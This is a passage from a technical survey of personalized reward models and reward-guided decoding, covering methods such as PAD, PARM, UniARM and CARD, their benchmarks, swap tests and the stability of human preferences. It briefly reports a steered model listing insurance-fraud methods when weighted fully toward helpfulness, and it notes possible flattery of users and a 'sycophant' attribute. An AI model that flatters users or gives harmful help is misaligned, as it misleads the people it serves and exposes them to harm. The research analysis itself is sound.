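For example, suppose two features have weights of 0.5 each and there are only two possible next tokens. The reference model gives both tokens 50% on each feature. After training, the first token gets 90% and the second 10% on one feature, and the reverse on the other. Each token then has a weighted log-ratio of 0.5 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.5 × log(0.1/0.5) = −0.51. The tokens tie, as they should, but a model with proper probabilities would give each 50%, for a log-ratio of 0.

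The extra −0.51 makes no difference when PAD picks the next token, because all the candidates follow the same prefix. But in training, PAD compares two whole responses, whose prefixes soon differ. A response with ten more positions like this one than the other would lose 5.1 units of reward just because the features disagree there. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), whose loss PAD adapts, avoids this problem because its normalizing term depends only on the prompt and so shifts all responses to that prompt equally.

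The successor-feature formula w_p · ψ is exact if the model continues the same way whatever the weights are, but PAD applies it to the best way of writing for each user, which changes with the weights. After "No", a model that steers toward warmth will write warmer text than the unguided model would, so the forecasts in ψ should change too. Barreto and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping each earlier policy (a rule for choosing actions) fixed and working out how well it would do under the new weights. In practice, PAD's features may already differ between users, since the copy can read the preference at the start of the prompt.

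PAD's scores can still be useful, because the loss fits them to the training comparisons and training can partly compensate for the stray constants. But the derivation doesn't guarantee that a token's score reflects the reward it will lead to, so the evidence that PAD works has to come from its test results.

### PAD's results

Chen and colleagues compared PAD's answers with those of the unguided Llama 3 8B model, using GPT-4 as the judge. The table gives PAD's win rates when the written preference named one quality at a time and when it named all three.

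| Test prompts | Qualities requested | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-Soups | One at a time | 74% | 92% | 88% | 84% |
| P-Soups | All three | 63% | 87% | 83% | 78% |
| HelpSteer2 | One at a time | 62% | 87% | 92% | 80% |
| HelpSteer2 | All three | 43% | 77% | 88% | 69% |

Helpfulness suffers most when PAD has to combine qualities. On HelpSteer2, it falls below 50%, so GPT-4 found the unguided answers more helpful.

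PAD also doesn't have the best average when the request covers all three qualities. Personalized Soups, which blends specialized models as rewarded soups does, averaged 81% on P-Soups. MetaAligner, which has a second model rewrite the finished answer, averaged 72% on HelpSteer2. PAD is ahead of both on the average score from separate reward models, but humor dominates that average. When requests covered one quality at a time on P-Soups, the average rose from 0.32 to 1.28, and more than four fifths of the increase came from humor.

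They also separated the effect of steering tokens from that of the reward model, which Kim and colleagues did not do in their tests of Drift. They used the same PAD scores either to pick each token or to choose the best of ten complete responses. Picking tokens raised the humor score from −0.92 to 0.82, while choosing among responses raised it only to −0.78, presumably because the frozen model writes few jokes and the ten responses therefore differed little in humor. For harmlessness, choosing among responses scored slightly higher, at 1.09 against 1.03 for picking tokens.

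PAD takes two to three times as long as ordinary generation, depending on whether it always picks the top token or samples one. Choosing the best of ten responses takes about ten times as long as ordinary generation. The reward model needs another 17 GB of memory, about as much as the frozen model.

The same reward model guided four other frozen models, with average win rates of 75 to 85%. Three of them, from the Gemma, Mistral and Llama 2 families, don't share Llama 3's tokenizer, so a developer would have to convert their candidate tokens before scoring them. The judges' humor results conflicted for Llama 2. GPT-4 rated PAD's answers funnier 56% of the time, but the humor score fell from 1.38 to 1.08.

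### Preferences the reward model has not seen

The main attraction of a written preference is that a user can ask for something the developer never planned for. Chen and colleagues support this with a bound on how much reward PAD could lose on a new preference:

loss ≤ T · φ_max · min_j ‖w_new − w_j‖

T is the length of the response in tokens, φ_max is the largest possible length of a feature vector, and the last factor is the distance from the new weights to the nearest weights that PAD already handles. PAD should therefore work almost as well for a new preference that is close to one it already handles.

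The bound is very loose. For a response of 128 tokens, with φ_max equal to 1 and a distance of only 0.1, it allows a loss of 12.8 units. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a user would almost never choose a response with a reward that much lower.

PAD's bound also rests on assumptions that PAD doesn't meet. The reward must be exactly linear in the features, the new weights must be correct, and the value functions for the earlier preferences must be exact. At each step, the decoder must pick the token with the highest value under any of those functions. PAD instead predicts one set of weights from the sentence and uses only that. If it predicts w_new incorrectly for an unusual request, the bound doesn't cover the error. Barreto and colleagues' theorem about combining earlier policies includes a penalty for errors in the value functions, but PAD's bound omits it.

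Chen and colleagues tested PAD on eight preferences, which they made by combining three choices: expert or elementary, informative or concise, and creative or factual. For all eight, PAD had a higher win rate against the unguided model than either MetaAligner or a prompt that stated the preference.

However, the reward model's training data already partly covered these qualities. It included HelpSteer2's ratings for complexity and verbosity, which overlap with the first two choices, and for correctness, which is close to "factual." The paper's sample training prompt also asks for an "expert and comprehensive" answer. The test shows that PAD can handle new wordings and combinations of qualities mostly covered in training. A harder test would use a preference unrelated to any of the training labels, such as wanting every explanation to begin with a historical example.

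### Putting numerical weights inside an adapter

*PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) takes a list of weights as input instead of a sentence. Its main baseline, GenARM, trains a separate token-level reward model for each dimension and combines their log-probabilities using the user's weights. Lin and colleagues object that this requires more computation as the number of dimensions grows, and that separately trained models may conflict when combined. PARM instead trains one reward model whose parameters depend on the weights.

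It does this by modifying LoRA. Ordinary LoRA leaves a large parameter matrix θ₀ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A. PARM puts a small matrix between them:

θ(α) = θ₀ + s · B W(α) A

Here α is the user's list of weights, which are nonnegative and add up to one, and s is a fixed scaling factor. In the experiments, W(α) is 8 by 8. One 4-by-4 block is the same for every user, another is a linear function of α, and the remaining entries are zero. Changing a user's weights therefore changes only 16 numbers in W(α) for each adapted matrix. B and A together hold about 65,000 numbers when the adapted matrix is 4,096 by 4,096.

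Lin and colleagues prove that, for fixed B and A of rank r, the products BWA span a space of r² dimensions, compared with r for ordinary LoRA. The extra dimensions matter when α changes between users, but for any single α, we could absorb W(α) into B and get an ordinary LoRA adapter of the same rank.

Each training step draws a random α, computes the Bradley-Terry loss for each dimension, and minimizes the α-weighted sum of these losses. Every α produces a language model whose probabilities add up to one, so PARM avoids PAD's problem with prefix constants.

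UniARM, from Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *UniARM*, changes how the weights enter. Its creators argue that PARM's separate block for preferences can mix up features that belong to different objectives. UniARM extracts one set of features for everyone, then scales and shifts them:

new feature = (1 + γ) × shared feature + η

Suppose a shared feature has a value of 2 and the user's weights produce γ = 0.5 and η = −0.4. The new value is (1 + 0.5) × 2 − 0.4 = 2.6. To compute γ and η, UniARM converts a short description of each objective into a vector and averages the vectors using the user's weights. In addition to the losses for the separate dimensions, it uses a loss for predicting which response has the higher weighted total.

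Both studies trained reward models with 7 billion parameters and used them to guide the 7-billion and 65-billion-parameter versions of Alpaca, an instruction-following model. They tried 11 settings of the weights on helpfulness and harmlessness. In the table, "area" is the region covered on a plot of the two scores, and "weighted score" is the average of α multiplied by the resulting scores.

| Frozen model | Method | Area, PARM study | Weighted score, PARM study | Area, UniARM study | Weighted score, UniARM study |
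|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | GenARM | 99.3 | 0.80 | 97.7 | 1.78 |
| Alpaca 7B | PARM | 113.4 | 2.59 | 109.0 | 2.75 |
| Alpaca 7B | UniARM | – | – | 129.2 | 3.58 |
| Alpaca 65B | GenARM | 114.8 | 1.81 | 111.7 | 1.99 |
| Alpaca 65B | PARM | 121.7 | 3.46 | 120.9 | 3.52 |
| Alpaca 65B | UniARM | – | – | 131.8 | 3.76 |

With the 7B model, PARM increased the area by 14% over GenARM, and UniARM increased it by another 18.5% over PARM. The gains were smaller with the 65B model, at 6% and 9%, but they didn't require training that model, which is nine times the size of the reward model.

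The weighted scores are less reliable. Lin and colleagues report that PARM improved on GenARM by 224%, but in Xie and colleagues' rerun the improvement was 54%, because GenARM scored much higher than before. A high weighted score also doesn't prove that the output follows the weights. A model that gave the same answers at every setting, scoring 3 on both qualities, would have a weighted score of 3, higher than PARM's 2.59. The spread of the results is better evidence of control. PARM's 11 results were spread fairly evenly along the trade-off, while GenARM's formed clusters.

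PARM also outperformed GenARM with three objectives, when a 1.1-billion-parameter reward model guided a 7-billion-parameter language model. It covered nearly twice GenARM's volume (82.1 against 44.4) and generated 512 tokens in 39 seconds, compared with GenARM's 48. UniARM matches PARM's speed and number of trained parameters.

The preference weights given to PARM can also change how the guided model responds to harmful requests. When asked how to commit insurance fraud without getting caught, the model listed methods if all the weight was on helpfulness and refused if all of it was on harmlessness. The limits on harmlessness discussed earlier therefore apply to α too.

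### Representing the user by a group or a learned vector

PAD and PARM need someone to state a preference, in words or numbers. CARD, from Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CARD*, learns from text the user has already written. It groups users whose writing is similar and trains a LoRA adapter for each group. Then it learns a vector of 128 numbers for each user, which adjusts the logits of the group's most probable tokens:

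new logits = group logits + β U (z ⊙ λ_u)

Here z is a summary, also 128 numbers long, of the model's internal state at this point in the text. The symbol ⊙ multiplies each number in z by the matching number in the user's vector λ_u. The matrix U, which all users share, turns the result into changes in token scores. CARD is only partly a decoding-time method, because the group adapter also changes the model that writes the text.

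CARD doesn't require users to compare responses. It treats each text the user wrote as the chosen response and the group model's answer to the same prompt as the rejected one. For a new user, it finds the nearest group and fits only λ_u.

Song and colleagues also ran PAD on their tasks. The table shows the output's word overlap (ROUGE-1) with what the real user wrote. The retrieval column gives the better score of two methods that put four similar past texts in the prompt.

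| Task | No personalization | PAD | Retrieval | CARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | 0.146 | 0.158 | 0.178 | 0.218 |
| Paper titles | 0.425 | 0.442 | 0.456 | 0.459 |
| Tweets | 0.497 | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.521 |
| Paper abstracts | 0.331 | 0.355 | 0.382 | 0.411 |
| Writing on a topic | 0.247 | 0.248 | 0.250 | 0.252 |
| Product reviews | 0.292 | 0.308 | 0.398 | 0.405 |

PAD helped a little on every task but always less than retrieval. This is unsurprising, since a written preference contains less information about someone's style than examples of their writing do. CARD did best in every row, though its lead over retrieval was small for titles, topics and reviews.

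It isn't clear how much of CARD's gain comes from personalization. In every training pair, a person wrote the chosen text and a model wrote the rejected one, so CARD could be learning what distinguishes human headlines from a model's, which would help all users. Removing the user's vector lowered the headline score from 0.218 to 0.148, but this removed the whole correction, including the parts that users share. With only five past texts per user, the score was still about 0.216. Swapping vectors between users would be a better test.

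Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, ran that kind of test on other methods. Their factorized ranking model uses a small network to score each candidate response. The network's inputs are the frozen model's internal representations of the prompt, the user's profile and the response, each a vector of 3,584 numbers. To train the network, they generated 64 responses per prompt and scored each by its word overlap with what the user actually wrote. The model learns no parameters for individual users, so a new user needs only a profile, such as a few past texts or a summary.

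They compared this ranker with PReF, LoRe, VPL and other methods that use labeled comparisons from each user, on recommendation explanations for three websites. The ranker scored about the same as VPL and higher than PReF and LoRe. They then gave every user someone else's fitted weights or profile. This changed the score of every trained method, including their own, by at most 0.0008, while the ranker's scores were between 0.17 and 0.26.

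So none of these methods chose better responses by knowing the user. Ma and colleagues explain that the frozen model already had the profile in its prompt when it wrote the candidates, so the personalization happened before the ranking. All that remained was to pick the response most like something a person would write. An improvement over an impersonal reward model therefore isn't enough to show that a method has learned anyone's tastes, though the result doesn't show that user weights are useless.

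The ranker can also steer the model's choice of tokens. When the frozen model is uncertain about the next token, the system computes which change to the model's internal state would raise the ranker's score and shifts the logits accordingly. On seven of nine datasets, steering was no better than choosing the best of four responses. For tweets, it beat choosing the best of 64, but for news headlines it was worse than a single unguided sample. Steering may have helped less here than in PAD's humor test because the profile in the prompt had already helped the model produce good candidates.

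### Preferences inside or outside the reward model

These designs differ in what a developer needs for a new user or a new quality, and in what anyone can inspect afterwards.

| Method | Needed for a new user | Needed for a new quality | What a person can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift (weights outside) | Some comparisons | One new attribute prompt | A named weight for each attribute |
| PReF (weights outside) | Some comparisons | New training data | Weights, but on dimensions named afterwards |
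| PAD | A written preference | A new phrase, if the model understands it | The sentence, but not the 4,096 weights |
| PARM | A list of weights | Retraining | The list, but not how it affects the score |
| UniARM | A list of weights | Perhaps a new description, otherwise retraining | The list and the descriptions |
| CARD | Past texts, to fit a vector | No separate qualities to add | Almost nothing |
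| Factorized ranking model | A profile | No separate qualities to add | The profile |

PAD is the easiest method to start with, because a new user can write one sentence and see a difference in the first answer. It is weaker at learning from the user's later choices. The developer could have a language model turn those choices into a written persona for PAD, but vague wording would still produce definite weights, with no measure of their uncertainty. If the weights are kept outside the reward model, each choice updates the estimate directly, and the curvature matrix shows which trade-offs the user's choices have not covered.

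PARM could also use weights inferred from a user's choices, though its tests used only weights that the researchers set. Its reward isn't a weighted sum of fixed scores, so logistic regression on difference vectors doesn't apply. With two dimensions, a developer could score the user's past comparisons at each of the 11 settings of α and keep the setting that best predicts the user's choices. This quickly becomes impractical with more dimensions, and PARM has shown good results only with two or three.

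How well PAD handles a new quality depends on what its reward model learned in training, and a user can't tell which words will work. Drift's attribute prompts have the same weakness, but a developer can score existing responses on a new attribute and check whether the scores make sense before giving it any weight. UniARM's use of descriptions may offer a compromise between the two, but Xie and colleagues tested it on the same objectives they used in training.

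Inspecting preferences matters most when they have side effects. A developer can spot and block Drift's "sycophant" attribute. But if PAD flatters a user who asked for encouragement, the request looks harmless and the flattery probably doesn't come from any single one of the 4,096 weights.

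## Testing whether the output suits the user better

Since stable and accurate weights can still produce text that the user dislikes, a developer has to show the user the text. A full test has six steps:

1. Set aside some of the user's choices before estimating the weights. Choices about the same prompt should stay together, since otherwise the estimator has already seen part of the test.
2. Predict the choices set aside, and compare the accuracy with that of one reward model for everyone.
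3. Generate responses to new prompts, with and without the user's weights.
4. Show the user both responses without labels, in random order, and ask which is better.
5. Compare the steered responses with those of the frozen model when its prompt contains a plain description of what the user wants.
6. Compare them with responses steered by another user's weights.

Giving the model a written description of the user's preferences takes almost no effort, so inferred weights are worth using only if they produce answers that suit the user better. Comparing these answers with ones steered by another user's weights shows whether the improvement is personal, because those weights would work just as well if steering improved answers for everybody.

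Few studies with real people go beyond predicting their choices. Drift and PAD, for example, calculate win rates using language models and reward models, rather than people, to judge the outputs.

### Where the choices come from

PRISM has an average of 19.5 choices per person, so a developer might set aside five of them for testing. One person's accuracy on five choices has a standard error of about 22 percentage points, so only averages over many people are informative. Kim and colleagues add that it is practically impossible to get the original annotators to judge newly generated text. PRISM-X has since brought back 530 of PRISM's participants, so it is possible, though expensive.

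Researchers have mostly turned to simulated users instead:

| Dataset | Users | Who made the choices | Choices per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Real people | The same people | 19.5 |
| PRISM as extended for PReF | Profiles of real people | GPT-4o | About 75 |
| Perspective | Invented personas | GPT-4 | 7,645 |
| PersonalLLM | Simulated users | Reward models | 9,402 |

To extend PRISM, Shenfeld and colleagues followed the procedure of PERSONA, an earlier project that used language models to play PRISM's participants. They kept 2,262 prompts on controversial subjects. For each prompt, a small language model criticized a stored response from the viewpoint of a randomly chosen participant and then revised it. GPT-4o read the profiles of 50 participants, including their age, religion and stated values, and picked whether each would probably prefer the original or the revision. This produced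 about 110,000 choices. The profiles belong to real people, but the choices are GPT-4o's predictions. The controversial prompts probably also make users disagree more than they would in everyday use.

Perspective contains the synthetic personas on which Kim and colleagues tested Drift. Its size let them train the reward models that judged Drift's output.

### Why good predictions can lead to worse text

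To predict a choice, a reward model only has to rank two existing responses, but decoding favors whatever scores highest, which may be unlike anything the user has judged. Suppose a user always picked 100-word answers over 300-word ones. A weight on brevity predicts all of these choices, but steering strongly with it could produce ten-word answers that the user never saw and wouldn't want. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) warns that this kind of failure may be worse for personal reward models because they learn from limited and perhaps narrow feedback. Steering individual tokens adds another source of error if a reward model trained on finished responses has to score unfinished ones.

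In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) first tested how well various reward models predicted users' held-out choices. They then added each reward model's token scores to the frozen language model's log-probabilities, as reward-guided decoding does, and checked whether the combined score still ranked the chosen response above the rejected one.

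The two results were only weakly related. On summaries of Reddit posts, Kendall's rank correlation between them was 0.08 to 0.31, depending on the size of the frozen model. Of any two methods, the one that predicted choices better also did better in the second test only about 54 to 66% of the time, when chance is 50%. On PRISM the correlation was 0.17 to 0.29.

On the Reddit summaries, LoRe's accuracy was 83% alone and 81% when combined with the frozen model. PReF's fell from 65% alone to between 47% and 50% when combined, while ranking the pairs by the frozen model's probabilities was correct 62 to 65% of the time. But this is weak evidence about the original PReF, because Rezk and colleagues had to modify it to score a single unfinished response, and its results varied widely between training runs.

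Their last test compared generated text with what the user actually wrote. In the dataset, Pref-LaMP, the task is to write the title of a research paper given its abstract. The dataset includes about 49 choices from each of 126 researchers, none of which were used to train the shared parts of the reward models. The table shows results for a frozen model with 7 billion parameters. Overlap is the ROUGE-1 score, out of 100, between the generated title and the researcher's own. The last column compares guided titles with unguided ones, using the same reward model that guided them to score both.

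| Method | Choices predicted correctly | Overlap with the real title | Win rate by its own reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personalization | – | 45.5 | – |
| One reward model for everyone | 85.0% | 46.0 | 99.9% |
| GenARM, also not personalized | 83.9% | 45.2 | 99.8% |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 46.0 | 73.7% |
| LoRe, trained differently | 85.0% | 41.1 | 96.3% |
| PReF, modified | 51.5% | 45.8 | 55.5% |
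| Similar past choices in the prompt | – | 48.9 | – |

The shared reward model predicted choices far better than LoRe did, but their overlap scores differ by only 0.01, so the user's weights seem to have had almost no effect on the titles. The last column is not evidence of quality, because GenARM's own reward model scored its titles higher than unguided ones almost every time, even though they were slightly further from the real titles.

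Part of the gap comes from how the researchers built the dataset. Each rejected title belongs to another paper with a similar abstract, so a reward model can often find the right title by checking which one fits the abstract, without learning anything about the user's taste. Overlap is also an imperfect measure, since a user might like a generated title better than their own.

Rezk and colleagues got the best results with the simplest method, which was to put eight of the user's past choices in the prompt, picked for their similarity to the new abstract. This scored about three points higher than the best reward model. The gain depended on the size of the frozen model, and with 0.5 billion parameters the same examples made the titles slightly worse than they were without personalization.

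### Choosing among drafts of the same answer

The gap also appears when a system picks the best of several finished drafts. Zhang and He (2026), in *Test-Time Personalization*, approximate the average quality of the selected draft as

μ + ρ σ c √(ln N)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the drafts' quality, N is the number of drafts, c is a constant, and ρ is the correlation between the reward model's scores and true quality. With ten drafts whose quality follows a normal distribution, always picking the best draft gains 1.54 standard deviations over the mean, on average. Picking the draft with the highest score gains 0.46 standard deviations if the correlation is 0.3 and loses the same amount if it is −0.3. When the correlation is negative, adding drafts makes the selected draft worse on average.

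Zhang and He measured quality by word overlap with the user's own text. When they used a shared reward model to choose paper titles, its scores correlated negatively with this overlap on 46% of the prompts. If the positive and negative correlations were equally strong, the shared model would achieve only 8% of the gain from a model whose correlation was positive on every prompt. This explains why it did no better than picking titles at random. Using a separate reward model for each user reduced the share of negative correlations to 37%. But for product reviews, a quarter of these personal models gave nearly the same score to every draft.

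To address this, they have each personal reward model predict both a score and its uncertainty, so that examples the model can't predict well have less influence during training. With 30 drafts to choose from, this closed 51 to 84% of the gap to perfect selection across five writing tasks. The users were those with the longest histories, so the result may not hold for someone who has made only a dozen choices.

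A reward model that can only tell good responses from obviously poor ones may be useless when all the drafts are decent, so a developer should measure its accuracy among drafts of the same answer.

### What Personalized RewardBench measures

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao et al., 2026) tested reward models on 2,830 questions about arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user. Every question comes with a rubric listing the points the user wants the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that followed the rubric and another that deliberately avoided it.

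Gemini 3 Flash itself had the best result on any of the three subjects, at 75.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 67% and 74%, and GPT-5.1 between 65% and 71%. Among reward models trained for personalization, VPL scored 58 to 67% and PAL about 50%, which is chance. But each user had only one question, so the researchers had to adapt methods that normally learn from several choices.

The general reward models received no information about the user, so their accuracy shows only how often the answer that suits the user also scores higher when the user is unknown. Human raters found the suitable answers somewhat better in general, giving them helpfulness scores of 4.9 to 5.0 out of 5, against 4.3 to 4.6 for the others. Adding the user's past questions to the input made the reward models less accurate. First turning those questions into a predicted rubric recovered the loss and often improved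 on the original accuracy.

The benchmark is also meant to predict which reward models will lead to better text. Ma and colleagues used six reward models to pick the best of 16 responses from a model with 0.5 billion parameters. The rank correlation between accuracy on the benchmark and the quality of the selected responses was 0.26, and 0.37 when they used the reward models for training instead. Two older benchmarks had correlations of 0.03 to 0.14. Ma and colleagues conclude that their benchmark is a faithful predictor, but two unrelated rankings of six models would correlate at 0.26 or more about a third of the time.

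*RMGAP* (2026) tested 24 reward models on requests that call for different kinds of answers. The best accuracy was 70% on pairs of responses and 49% when the model had to find the best of several. Guessing succeeds less often on the second task, so the lower accuracy doesn't necessarily mean the models judged worse.

### PReF's test with 28 volunteers

Shenfeld and colleagues had 28 volunteers judge new text. All were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers in science and technology at Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer saw two answers to each of 30 prompts and picked the better one or neither.

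PReF used each volunteer's first 15 choices to estimate their weights and the last 15 as the test, and the volunteers didn't know about this division. In each test choice, one answer came from GPT-4o without personalization, and the other was a revision of that answer. GPT-4o wrote many revisions, each following randomly chosen traits such as "formal" or "humorous," and PReF selected the one that scored highest under the volunteer's weights. All the answers were single paragraphs.

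The personalized answers had a win rate of 67%, with a 95% confidence interval of 57.4% to 76.6%. The whole interval is well above 50%, so the volunteers as a group preferred the personalized answers.

The interval is about twice as wide as it would be if all 420 test choices were independent, presumably because people differed a lot. Some preferred the personalized answer almost every time, while others were close to indifferent. (The chart of individual results shows 25 people, not 28.) Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that their reward dimensions, which they learned from simulated users with seven pairs of opposite traits, didn't cover what the nearly indifferent people cared about. If people varied as much in a larger study, narrowing the interval to five points either way would take about 100 volunteers.

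The study can't show how much of the volunteers' preference for the personalized answers came from personalization. Every personalized answer had gone through a revision that the baseline hadn't, and a revised answer may be better for everyone, or livelier or longer. Selecting revisions at random or with another volunteer's weights would have separated these effects from personalization. Shenfeld and colleagues also compared PReF with a prompt describing the user's preferences, but only with simulated users.

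The result supports inferring weights from 15 choices and using them to rerank answers to new prompts. The study didn't test token steering, longer texts or people outside two universities. UserAlign's study of 960 people was much larger, but it didn't test whether preferences carry over to new prompts.

### When a language model is both user and judge

In most of the simulated tests, a language model supplies the user's choices and then judges the result. In BPM's main tests, the same model received the same persona description for both jobs. Suppose this model associates warmth with exclamation marks. It picks responses with exclamation marks when it plays a user who likes warmth. The fitted weights then favor exclamation marks, the personalized model writes more of them, and the judge gives the result a high score. A real person who asked for warmth might find the result irritating, but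 the tests would not show this because they had no human participants.

Using a different judge removes some of this circularity. Shen and colleagues had a second language model judge BPM's stories, and BPM still beat an equal blend of the specialized networks. This makes it less likely that BPM had just learned one model's quirks, but two language models may share a stereotype of what a literary editor or a children's librarian likes. The reward models that judged Drift are less independent, since they were trained on GPT-4's labels for the same personas.

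How well such judges match people depends on what they have to judge. In Personalized RewardBench, a language model agreed with human raters on 97.5% of the pairs. However, both the model and the raters were given the rubric, and the raters weren't the users. The pairs were also easy, since one answer averaged about 4.9 out of 5 for following the rubric and the other about 1.5. The agreement shows that a language model can apply explicit criteria, which is much easier than guessing a person's taste. GPT-4 predicted only about 57% of PRISM participants' choices from what they had written about themselves.

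Random errors by a judge would make a method look worse than it is. If users preferred the personalized answer 70% of the time and the judge agreed with them on 57% of the pairs, whichever answer they preferred, the measured win rate would be about 53%. A reported win rate of 80 or 90% can't come from a judge that makes this many random errors. Either the judge predicts the user's preferences much more accurately, as it does when the user is a persona it was told to play, or its errors systematically favor the method.

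Simulated tests are still useful for finding bugs and discarding weak methods, since a method that can't satisfy a consistent persona after learning from 100 of its choices is unlikely to satisfy a person after learning from 15. Before using a language model as a judge for real users, a developer should measure and report how often it agrees with a sample of those users on the same pairs of outputs.

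### Swapping weights between users

A swap test compares a user's own weights with someone else's. Shen and colleagues chose two pairs of personas for each of BPM's three tasks and fitted a model to 500 choices from each persona. Both personas in each pair then judged the same outputs from their two models. In all six pairs, each persona preferred the model fitted to its own choices.

This is stronger evidence of personalization than a win rate against an equal blend, because both personas should have preferred a model that was just better at writing. But the same language model produced both the choices and the verdicts.

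The personas also differ from one another far more than most users do. For radiology summaries, one persona is an emergency doctor who wants the urgent conclusion in as few words as possible, and another is a ward clinician who considers omissions worse than extra length. Weights that captured only a preference for length might be enough to tell such personas apart. Shen and colleagues checked this by comparing stories from a model fitted to a children's librarian with stories from one fitted to a literary editor, keeping only pairs that differed in length by at most 10%. The librarian persona preferred its own model's story in 54 of 55 cases, while the literary editor persona preferred the librarian model's story in only 5 of 49. The pattern was the same when the stories were also equally easy to read, so these two models differed in more than length and reading level.

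Shen and colleagues also mixed the scoring rules of a literary editor and a publisher of genre fiction in different proportions, and fitted BPM to choices made with each mixture. As the choices shifted toward genre fiction, the resulting stories did worse with a fixed literary judge and, overall, better with a fixed genre judge.

In a swap test with one human participant, an author of the paper chose image captions first as an editor of picture books for young children and then as a magazine editor who likes vivid prose. Without knowing which model was which, the author preferred the matching model in 89 of 94 decided comparisons as the picture-book editor and in 93 of 96 as the magazine editor. This shows that the procedure works with human choices, but the author was playing roles and knew what the researchers hoped to find.

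By contrast, the quality of the selected text hardly changed when Ma and colleagues ran a swap test on recommendation explanations. The results may differ because their frozen model already had the user's profile in its prompt, whereas BPM's models had no description of the persona. BPM's exaggerated personas or the use of word overlap to measure quality may also explain the difference.

A swap test for a real product should pair users at random, because pairing users with opposite tastes would exaggerate the benefit to a typical user, and pairing users with nearly identical tastes would hide it. The users should also judge output steered by the population's average weights, which may suit many of them about as well as output steered by their own.

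### How current the models are

Most of these results come from small or older models. PReF's volunteers judged answers from GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. Drift steered models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, and Rezk and colleagues guided models with at most 7 billion. The BPM study and Zhang and He's work used newer but even smaller generators, with 2 to 4 billion parameters.

These studies use newer commercial models mainly to score responses, as in Personalized RewardBench, or to generate them. *P-GenRM* (2026) used responses from six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had three language models score them against users' rubrics. This tested whether reward models rank the six generators correctly. It didn't steer any of the generators or ask the users to judge the responses. None of these studies had people blindly judge the output of a leading late-2026 model steered with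 those people's own inferred preference weights.

The comparison with a written prompt is the one most likely to turn out differently with newer models, because larger models in Rezk and colleagues' tests made better use of past choices in the prompt. A developer working with a current model should therefore run that comparison before building anything to estimate weights.

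## Keeping the weights valid as the user's preferences vary

Weights that fit a user today may not fit them next month or on a different task. People answer the same question differently on different days, want different things from different tasks, and change their minds over time, sometimes because of what the system has shown them. A developer should average out random variation but follow real changes, which is hard because a single surprising choice could be either.

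### Asking the same question twice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test on language-model responses. Participants compared pairs of responses from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68% of cases. The rate was 74% for pairs where they had first called one response much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better.

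The 68% has a standard error of at least five points. The researchers also picked pairs that differed substantially, so people may be less consistent about everyday pairs. Even so, the result suggests a limit on how well any weights can predict choices. If these users pick their usual favorite 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, they would agree with themselves 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, and even perfect weights could predict only about 80% of their choices.

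Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched PRISM for similar exchanges that the same person had scored more than once. In 136 of 683 cases (20%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Among 44 conflicting scores of identical exchanges, the researchers attributed 57% to people having no real preference and 32% to people forming one on the spot. They separated these explanations partly by judging whether the content gave people anything to care about, so the shares are a judgment rather than a measurement. Even so, asking a user to compare two greetings reveals little about their preferences.

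Larger studies have examined how consistently people decide which of two hypothetical patients should receive a donated kidney, a very different decision. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 52 people who answered the same questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. When nearly everyone agreed on the right patient, people stuck to their usual choice at least 99% of the time. In divisive cases, they did so 86 to 88% of the time, so any two of a person's answers to the same case agreed about 80% of the time. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) followed 404 people for three to five sessions within two weeks. On average, people changed their answers 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when each patient had several advantages over the other.

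### Preferences that depend on the question

Such changes may occur because people often have no ready-made preference to report. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) describes the view that people often construct one while answering, so equivalent questions can produce different answers.

The classic example is preference reversal, which Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) demonstrated in three experiments in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*. People chose between a bet with a high chance of winning and a bet with a larger prize, such as an 80% chance of $5 and a 10% chance of $40. They later put a price on each bet separately. Those who had chosen the safer bet often set a higher price on the riskier one. The proposed explanation is that people price a bet by starting from the prize and adjusting downward, so the prize dominates the price, whereas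 they have no such starting point when choosing between two bets.

Ratings, sliders and comparisons might therefore give different weights for the same user. A difference in length is obvious when two answers appear side by side, but someone reading a single answer may hardly notice how long it is. Weights estimated from comparisons would then overstate how much length matters in ordinary use. The wording of a request can also affect how people rate it. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harmfulness ratings for requests, Ghafouri and colleagues found 281 cases where one person had rated two wordings of the same request. In 17% of them, the ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100.

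### Stable values beneath noisy choices

Inconsistent answers don't prove that a user's underlying values are unstable, because some inconsistency is expected under the Bradley-Terry model even when the weights never change. With weights of (0.61, 0.59) from the running example, a user who judged a pair with d = (2, 2) twice would give the same answer 85% of the time. For d = (−1, 1), where the responses have almost equal rewards, the figure is only 50%. Boerstler and colleagues found this pattern in divisive cases, where people changed their answers more when their fitted weights gave the two patients similar totals.

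Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks a response in 75% of contexts can have a weak but real preference. They object that a noise model can't distinguish such a preference from no preference, or from a reaction to the wording or order of the options. A developer can check for order effects by repeating a comparison with the responses swapped. If the user keeps picking the response on the left, those choices aren't evidence of how much the user values warmth.

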